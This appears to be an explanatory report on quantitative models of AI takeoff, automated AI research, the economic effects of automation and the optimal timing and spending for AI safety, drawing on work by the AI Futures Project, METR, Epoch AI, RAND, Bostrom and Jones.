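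The gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% largely determines takeoff speed. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute keeps growing 5.6-fold a year, crossing it takes a little over five years. If automated research makes algorithms improve eightfold a year instead of twofold, crossing it takes three years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews earlier models and gives a median of 2050 for Cotra's and 2040 for Davidson's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 2053 and 2043. In both accounts, Davidson's model, which includes feedback, has a median ten years earlier than Cotra's. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

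### Extrapolating to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The project originally set the compute requirement by extrapolating from tests of existing AI systems rather than from the brain. METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds at a set rate, usually 50% or 80%.

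The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster guesses what time horizon AI would need to meet that definition, then extends the time horizon trend to see when it reaches that level.

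Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours, for example, takes about 11 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that is 44 months. Requiring three working years instead of one adds only about six months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings take 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point, though nobody knows when. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, a steady trend put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than an accelerating one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the parameter controlling this bend could move the date from 2028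 to 2049.

Time horizons inferred from benchmark scores may also overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that the gap was growing, so the inferred trend is wrong as well as the level.

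By August 2026 the forecasters preferred a different starting point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

Months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

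Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give log₂(19/1), or 4.25, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The current uplift was hard to estimate. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to an Anthropic staff survey had averaged 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030 if the current uplift were 1.04 and in September 2027 if it were 4.

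The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and they found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

### How labour and experiments become progress

The full model calculates research progress in small steps of time, and each step changes the conditions for the next.

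The model begins with effective compute, which determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Human engineers concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does half of the tasks almost instantly and people do the other half, the work goes twice as fast, and if AI does 90%, it goes ten times as fast. The model's speedups are slightly larger than these, because it lets extra work on one task partly make up for too little work on another.

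Coding labour then combines with the compute that a company uses for experiments. The formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function, is:

X = [*a*C^ρ + (1 − *a*)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which useful experiments get done, C is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and *a* sets the relative importance of C and L. Both inputs are adjusted for diminishing returns before they enter the formula. For example, quadrupling the number of coders only about doubles L, because many people working at once get in each other's way. The parameter ρ controls how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and when ρ is a large negative number, the scarcer input limits X. The model's median value for ρ is about −0.15, so if a company kept adding coders without adding compute, its experiment rate would eventually level off.

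The AI Futures Project then multiplies X by "research taste", the company's skill at choosing which experiments to run, to get research effort. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the weakest human researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly until AI overtakes most of the staff.

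Research effort raises software efficiency S according to a rule from the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

When β is above zero, progress gets harder as software improves, so constant effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. Finally, the model multiplies S by training compute to get the new effective compute, and the calculation starts again.

Some of the inputs come from data, but the ones that decide takeoff speed mostly come from judgement:

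| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Growth of time horizons so far | Measured in tests, though forecasters disagree about which years to fit |
| Horizon or uplift at the Automated Coder | Judgement; in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing a new model |
| Future growth in compute and staff | Projected from past trends |
| Research speed with unlimited coders | Judgement, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 times the current speed |
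| How fast AI research taste improves | Inferred from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |

Even past software progress is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on its training objective fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR assumes in its simpler model that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Part of the gap could come from a real speedup, and part from the GPT-2 measure leaving out improvements in what models can do after training.

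### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

The milestone after the Automated Coder is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. The time between the two depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

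The model converts research ability into general ability very roughly, so its later dates are less reliable. Lifland's December 2025 version gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

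Short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same simulations, because settings that make automation powerful before the Automated Coder arrives also make it powerful afterwards. A funder who treats the two as independent will underestimate the chance of getting both. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, since far more compute would be available if the Automated Coder arrived later, and that could speed up takeoff.

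### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Once AI can do AI research without people, two opposing effects determine whether progress keeps accelerating. Better software makes the AI systems doing the research more productive, but the remaining problems are harder. Modellers often summarise the net effect as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

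To double software efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But if AI does all the research, and its output rises in proportion to software efficiency, effort also arrives twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing by two gives:

Length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

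At *r* = 1.2 the factor is about 0.89, so the intervals shrink and, mathematically, infinitely many of them fit into about nine times the length of the first. At *r* = 0.8 the factor is about 1.19, so progress continues but slows. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that compute stays fixed. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth | Time for all ten |
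|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

No real process would follow the last row to the end, because software has physical limits and a company has to train a new model before it benefits from most improvements. Lifland and colleagues added this training time to their model in August 2026, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

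The AI Futures Project models a similar competition, between improving research taste and ideas that are getting harder to find. In its median case from December 2025, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the last, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.8. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. In the group's earlier model, behind its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an *r* of about 2. Superintelligence is still possible if the doublings from taste alone slow down, because growing compute and better coding also contribute.

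Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback with people still doing part of the work. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in compute or human labour, if:

(effect of software on further improvement) + (effect of software on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

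If the first term is 0.4 because good ideas are running out, the loop through AI ability has to contribute more than 0.6. The paper calculates that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Its rough estimate of the rise per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, well below the threshold. But the figure has been rising, and AI can pass the threshold later as it takes over more of the research.

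In a note by two of the paper's authors, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and identifies the effect of AI ability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. More data on this link came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the main result was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

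Outsiders can't check whether AI caused the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that was still active in November 2026, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speedup in 2024, when coding agents were still poor and the company began large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from this training a year later. If so, the speedup would be a one-off change in the rate of progress, and extrapolating a feedback loop from it would be a mistake. The public benchmark scores fit this explanation too.

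The AI Futures Project assumed METR's estimate was correct and kept only the simulation runs that matched it. Even in their most aggressive version, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In the matching runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the date later, because the runs that met both conditions had slower growth. Filtering is a sensible way to combine a model with new data, but here it relies on a small, unusual group of runs. It also can't correct an error in a structural assumption that every run shares.

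### Is experiment compute a bottleneck?

A thousand automated researchers with only enough chips for ten experiments may not get much more done than a hundred researchers with the same chips. If so, automating the researchers would speed up progress only briefly. People who expect a rapid "software-only" takeoff have to believe that the researchers would find ways around the chip shortage, such as running smaller experiments or choosing better ones.

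Historical data has not settled whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour and compute replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its baseline version finds that the two are substitutes. A second version, which allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, finds that they are complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. The answer depends on whether small experiments reveal enough about large models, and data on four companies provides little evidence about how well automated researchers would manage with small experiments.

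*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the strong claim that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons did grow at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. But OpenAI's research staff also grew over those years, so the correlation can't show whether compute or staff caused the progress.

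Adding research labour also has limits, because some research has to happen in sequence. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even with millions of virtual researchers. More chips would not fully solve this problem, although faster AI systems might.

Anthropic's acceleration, if AI caused it, is the strongest recent argument that AI research can speed up despite compute shortages. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster its researchers must have become. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speedup in labour must be the square of that, about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps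 ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

On these figures, scarce compute cancels most of the gain from extra labour, but the pace still doubles. The calculation can't prove that compute only partly limits the pace, because Cotra assumes the equal weights. The staff reports are separate evidence, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but this doesn't rule out one appearing once AI does all the research.

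METR's simpler timelines model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. Changing the relative importance of labour and compute has surprisingly little effect on that date, because both are growing quickly. The date depends much more on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more tasks. The relative importance of labour and compute matters more for takeoff, when labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips.

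### What a policy analyst can change

Most of the inputs an analyst can change in these models concern compute. The analyst can lower the growth of a company's total compute to represent export controls or a shortage of electricity, or change how the company divides it between training, experiments and running automated coders. Changes to these inputs can also represent the cap, introduced earlier, on compute used to improve AI. The number of human researchers is another input. A rule that keeps new AI models out of research for a time, such as the 60-day wait, requires a change to the equations, because it delays the point at which a better AI model starts speeding up the development of its successors.

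The estimated effect of each intervention depends on how strongly a shortage of compute limits research, which is disputed. Suppose a law halves a company's experiment compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, as in Cotra's calculation, research immediately slows by 29%, since the square root of one half is 0.71. If compute is a complete bottleneck, research slows by half. If automated researchers can easily make up for missing chips, the effect could be negligible. The initial slowdown also delays the next improvement in AI researchers, so an error in the assumption about compute grows as the simulation runs.

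An analyst also has to check the assumptions behind a forecast's baseline. Lifland and colleagues assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so an analyst using their forecasts has to add any pause that a company has already promised.

The output is a set of dates, with no probability of catastrophe. A policy that delays the Automated Coder by six months and one that adds six months between the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence can produce the same date for superintelligence, so the dates alone can't show which policy is safer. The later delay would give people more capable AI systems to study and use in safety research, but those systems would also be in operation for longer before anyone had solved alignment.

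## Modelling AI investment and the wider economy

The takeoff models treat the growth of AI companies' compute as an input. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, calculates that growth from economic decisions, through a loop between AI investment, automation and output. The model suits economic questions, such as how much a tax on chips would slow automation, but its results depend on assuming an unusually far-sighted investor.

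### From money to effective compute

GATE tracks the world's effective compute, C, which changes over time according to:

dC/dt = (growth rate of S) × C − δC + I × H × S

S is software efficiency, δ is the share of hardware that fails or becomes obsolete each year, I is the value of new hardware at normal prices, and H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware performs each year. Better software improves every chip already in use, unlike better hardware, which helps only the chips people buy afterwards. At the model's starting values, software improves by 70% a year and 30% of hardware is lost each year. Effective compute would therefore grow by about 40% a year at first if software research continued but nobody bought new chips.

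Research spending raises S and H, with diminishing returns. For software:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match past progress. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%. With the default φ of 0.32, the same budget produces less than half the original growth rate once software is ten times as efficient. Growth slows further as S and H approach ceilings, which Epoch AI bases partly on physical limits and partly on rough guesses.

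Buying hardware in a hurry costs extra, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

total spending = I × [(1 + *a*x)^χ − 1] / (χ*a*x)

Here x is the new hardware as a share of the existing stock, *a* is a timescale of two years, and χ, which is 4 by default, controls how steeply costs rise. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. The surcharge is milder for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, where doubling the stock in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price.

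### From compute to work

Some of the effective compute goes into training AI systems, which determines how many kinds of task they can do. The share of tasks that AI can do is:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C* − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C* is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upward somewhat for extra computation when the system is in use. The share of tasks already automated, f₀, is 10% by default. The automated share starts to rise when C* passes C₀ and reaches 100% at C₁. Epoch AI puts C₁ at 10^36.5 operations, based on Cotra's biological anchors, and C₀ at about 10^30.5. Between them, each tenfold increase in C* automates another 15% of all tasks.

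The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The number working on a task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute one worker needs, which ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. GATE makes 10^28 operations a year available for running AI in 2025, enough for ten trillion workers on the easiest task or 10,000 on the hardest. For comparison, the human labour force is about 3.6 billion.

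### From work to output

World output, Y, comes from a standard formula in growth economics:

Y = A × K^0.35 × W^0.65

A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant, K is ordinary capital, and W is the combined labour of people and AI. Users can also add a factor in fixed supply, such as land. W depends on *n*, the number of people and digital workers doing each task:

W = (average of *n*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

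In GATE, the parameter ρ controls substitution between tasks, much as ρ controls substitution in the AI Futures Project's formula for experiments. GATE keeps it below zero, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest of the economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

A simplified case shows how strongly output depends on ρ. Suppose there are unlimited digital workers for every automated task, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and the capital stock stays the same. The formula then gives an upper limit on output, as a multiple of output without automation. The columns use the lowest, default and highest values of ρ that GATE allows.

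| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −5 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 45 | 7,900 |

An economy whose output rises 1.8-fold in three years grows by about 22% a year. GATE can therefore produce very fast growth while people still do most kinds of work, if automation happens quickly.

### The default run and the planner behind it

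With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. At the recent average of about 3% a year, output doubles in 23 years. At 23% a year, it would double in a little over three. *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI's June follow-up (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), calls the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) put the odds at around one in a thousand in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

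The figure is so high largely because a single imaginary planner makes the decisions in GATE, which has no companies, governments or markets. The planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to give a representative household the most satisfaction over time. It discounts the future by 5% a year and knows exactly how much compute each stage of automation will require.

Such a planner invests long before AI earns anything. Employers pay the world's workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI is certain to take over all that work, spending $25 trillion could be worthwhile even if it brought full automation forward by only six months, ignoring discounting and the cost of running the AI. The default run invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output.

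Nobody can check the growth figure until 2027 is over, but the investment figure was wrong from the start. Epoch AI itself estimates actual spending on AI computing equipment when the run begins at about $200 billion a year, or 0.2% of world output. Even the whole $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres would cover only 2% of the planner's budget for 2025. The projected growth depends on investment that didn't happen, so the run is a poor baseline for judging real-world policies.

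Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but they accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. Such omissions seem more likely to account for most of a hundredfold difference, since investors face possible regulation and taxes and can't be sure that AI will ever do every job.

### Changing the settings

Benzell and Fradkin experimented with the online version of GATE. When Benzell raised the compute needed for full automation, C₁, to the maximum of 10^41 operations, the model still projected 10% growth in 2030. One reason is how GATE sets C₀, the compute at which automation starts. The user sets the gap between C₀ and C₁ as a fraction of the gap between today's largest training run and C₁, measured in powers of ten. The default is 55%, so raising C₁ about 30,000-fold raises C₀ only about 100-fold, and growth can accelerate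 well before automation is complete.

Lowering the fraction to 40% makes automation start later and then proceed faster. In Fradkin's test, this delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin was suspicious that a number nobody knows could shift the results so much. Neither economist found a setting that avoided very fast growth within a few years, which is a bigger problem for anyone planning around these forecasts.

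Making tasks harder to substitute for one another lowers the limits in the table above. But Potlogea and Ho found that bottlenecks much stronger than the default usually did not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years. This may be because, even at ρ = −5, automating 30% of tasks can raise output by about a third, or roughly ten years of normal growth.

Higher adjustment costs lead the planner to spread compute purchases over more years. Doubling the hardware stock in a year costs 4.3 times the normal price if χ is 3, the lowest value GATE allows, and 24 times if χ is 5, the highest. But a planner certain of enormous returns will pay a surcharge that would deter a real company, so GATE probably understates how much supply problems slow investment.

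An optional add-on models investors' uncertainty. The planner starts with several possible automation curves, which are identical at first but level off at different points, and rules out each curve once AI passes the point where it levels off. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign equal odds to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and reaching 100%. They also made the planner undervalue research, because real companies capture only part of the benefit from their discoveries. Undervaluing research alone barely changed investment in 2025. Adding the uncertainty cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around 75 times the actual share.

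They also stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak. Growth passed 30% a year only around full automation, compared with 50–70% automation in the default run.

These changes slow growth, but users still can't simulate a permanent stall in AI progress. Epoch AI built the uncertainty add-on so that full automation always turns out to be possible, however much the planner doubted it. A user can make the planner believe that AI might never automate more than 30% of tasks, but can't run the model in a world where that is true.

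### What the critics dispute

Benzell and Fradkin think very powerful AI could arrive soon, but they doubt that it could raise world output so quickly. Growth of more than 20% in a year for the whole economy is an average that includes the output of people who mine by hand, clean buildings or build houses. In GATE, digital workers can replace people in all these jobs without anyone building robots first. Epoch AI admits that this leads to some unrealistic predictions. Fradkin adds that companies often spend years reorganising around a new technology before their output rises.

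Both economists also object to using a single value of ρ, which implies that trimming hedges and driving buses substitute for each other exactly as well as any other two tasks. Benzell advises users to choose a lower value than the average pair of tasks would suggest, because a few essential tasks can hold back everything else. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, is more concerned that ρ never changes, because AI that starts as an assistant to experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. Potlogea and Ho's runs with stronger bottlenecks largely address Benzell's point but not Golub's, since ρ stays fixed throughout each run.

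Before the release, Benzell had asked Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate directly. If AI takes over all work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers did. Governments can also change national saving by borrowing. In GATE, saving depends on the preferences of one household. Letting users set the rate would be cruder in theory but more useful for policy, because they could match it to actual investment and then vary it.

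Potlogea and Ho reply that other critics find GATE too cautious. The model leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, and it can't produce a software-only takeoff unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. They conclude that nobody should be confident either that AI will cause growth above 30% a year or that it won't. They also worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look sensible would amount to choosing the answer in advance.

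That worry is reasonable, but the errors that critics on both sides point to may not cancel out, because a shortage of robots and slow reorganisation would matter most in the first few years, while new technology would probably add more later. GATE is therefore better evidence that full automation could greatly speed up growth than it is for any particular date.

### Which policy questions GATE can answer

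A user can cap the size of training runs, tax hardware or change the return on AI research, and then see how automation, investment and output respond. Epoch AI recommends relying on the model much more for the general pattern of these effects than for specific numbers. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best path. If a result looks odd, the user can change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

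GATE can't show how a policy would affect wages or interest rates, because it has no markets. It also leaves out competition. Companies racing each other may train similar systems, but GATE's planner never duplicates work. GATE would therefore show no compute savings from a rule that made companies share their results, even though such a rule could save a lot.

The standard version also cannot show that slowing AI is worthwhile, because its planner values only consumption and it includes no risk of catastrophe. A cap on training runs removes options from a planner who has already chosen the best path, so it either makes the household worse off or makes no difference. Golub noted that AI's dangers might make slower development better for society. Testing that idea requires a model that counts the harm from those dangers, as economic models that include catastrophe do.

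### The price of restricting AI to tools

A model from RAND, a policy research organisation, estimates what one very broad restriction would cost. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65

L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace, from one to ten. Technology, A, improves in both worlds, but in Agent World the AI systems can do research on their own. N depends on investment in computing hardware, which is an input to the model, set between 0.3% and 10% of output, so the results don't depend on a planner with perfect foresight. But AI agents in the model can replace people in any job, without the bottlenecks that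 GATE includes.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. Average growth was 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, and by 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.6 times as large. A few runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. The gap depended most on how many agents a given amount of compute can support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and varied it across a thousandfold range.

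The model then calculates how large the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost output. Counting only the years to 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP. The lower figure is for a very risk-averse decision-maker, who gives less weight to the few runs in which agents make everyone extremely rich. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

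If a government valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times annual GDP (an invented figure), restricting AI to tools would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points to be worth its cost up to 2045. Sytsma's model can't be used to estimate the actual reduction, because it assumes that AI agents are safe. It also assumes that the economy adapts to them smoothly, so it probably overstates the cost of the restriction over those 20 years.

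Sytsma also estimates that if agents could start to multiply themselves one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of annual GDP in the median case (90% range 20% to 380%), or 5% for each month. This overstates the cost of delaying agents by a year, because the method moves the whole economy forward, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. By the same formula, an economy growing steadily at 2% without agents would gain about 20% of GDP. Subtracting that leaves roughly 40% as the cost of the delay.

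## Estimating how time and safety effort reduce risk

Sytsma's model estimates the cost of restricting AI. To compare that cost with the benefit, modellers also need a safety-returns curve, which shows how the chance of catastrophe changes with the time or money spent preparing. The curve quantifies alignment difficulty, since it falls more slowly when alignment is harder. Modellers choose its shape and slope largely by judgement, and their choices differ widely.

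### A risk that falls every year

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) asks which arrival date for superintelligence would minimise total existential risk. Creating the first superintelligence is a "step risk", a danger that comes with a single event. Asteroids and nuclear war are "state risks", which accumulate over time. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it also prolongs exposure to state risks that an aligned superintelligence could remove.

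McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This guess falls between the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI this century, which assumes people work hard to reduce the risk, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible if nobody had done any alignment work. Each extra year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

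On Ord's figures, the state risks add about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of research removes. Other new technologies add more risk. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, or a little under 0.1% a year if spread evenly over the century.

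The estimate of one point a year isn't based on data. McAleese defends it by arguing that existential risks differ by orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. This argument works for the comparison with asteroids and nuclear war. It is less convincing for new technologies, because if research were ten times less productive than McAleese guessed, a year of delay would remove about as much risk as it added.

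McAleese also assumed that each year of delay reduces risk by the same amount. Progress might slow as researchers solve the easy problems first, but later years might also have more researchers, working on systems more like the eventual superintelligence. McAleese guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. If the downside of waiting is also the same every year, and the first year of delay is worthwhile, then so is every later year until alignment is solved. Delay would stop being worthwhile sooner if it had diminishing returns, or if it led to a "hardware overhang", in which chips become so cheap that many more groups can afford to build a superintelligence.

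### Finding the best delay

In an invented example with diminishing returns, AI risk starts at 20% and halves with every ten years of preparation. Waiting adds other existential risk at a constant rate of *b* a year. After a delay of *t* years:

Total risk = 0.20 × 2^(−t/10) + b × t

The first term falls at a rate of 0.20 × (ln 2 / 10) × 2^(−t/10) a year. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, waiting at first removes AI risk at a rate of 1.39 percentage points a year, and this rate also halves every ten years. It makes sense to wait for as long as the rate is higher than *b*. The best delay is where they are equal:

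0.0139 × 2^(−t/10) = b

t = 10 × log₂(0.0139 / b)

| Other risk per year | Best delay | AI risk left | Other risk added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 1.4% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5% | 15 years | 7.1% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| 1.5% | None | 20% | 0% | 20% |

At 1.5% a year, waiting adds more risk than it removes even on the first day, so the formula gives a negative number. Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, since only one existential catastrophe can happen. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk instead gives delays of about 38, 16 and 2 years, but the two-year delay lowers the total risk by less than 0.2 percentage points.

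Doubling the starting risk, or halving the other risk that each year of waiting adds, lengthens the best delay by one halving time, which is ten years here. If alignment is harder and the risk takes 20 years to halve, the best delay rises from 38 years to 56 when waiting adds 0.1% a year of other risk, but falls from 15 years to 9 when it adds 0.5% a year. This is because harder alignment leaves more risk to remove later, but also means that each early year of delay removes less risk. People who discover that alignment is harder than they thought should therefore wait longer only if waiting adds little other risk.

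The harm from waiting also depends on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people already alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today would otherwise die eventually, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so delay could mean that more of them die even if no other catastrophe happens.

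About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, using 0.75% for *b* in the example gives a crude estimate of about nine years for the best delay. Results from Bostrom's more detailed models, which allow for safety progress, quality of life and the declining value of extra years, suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best plan is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

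The rate of safety progress in these models is an assumed value to vary, not a measured one. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned against fixating on the specific numbers. He had also set aside a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk. A funder who cares about future generations can't adopt the paper's recommended timing, because extinction would be far worse on that view.

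### How much to spend

Spending on safety can also reduce risk without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

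Jones's safety-returns curve can be written as:

Risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, G is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, the danger comes after ten years, and the model gives no weight to future generations. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years.

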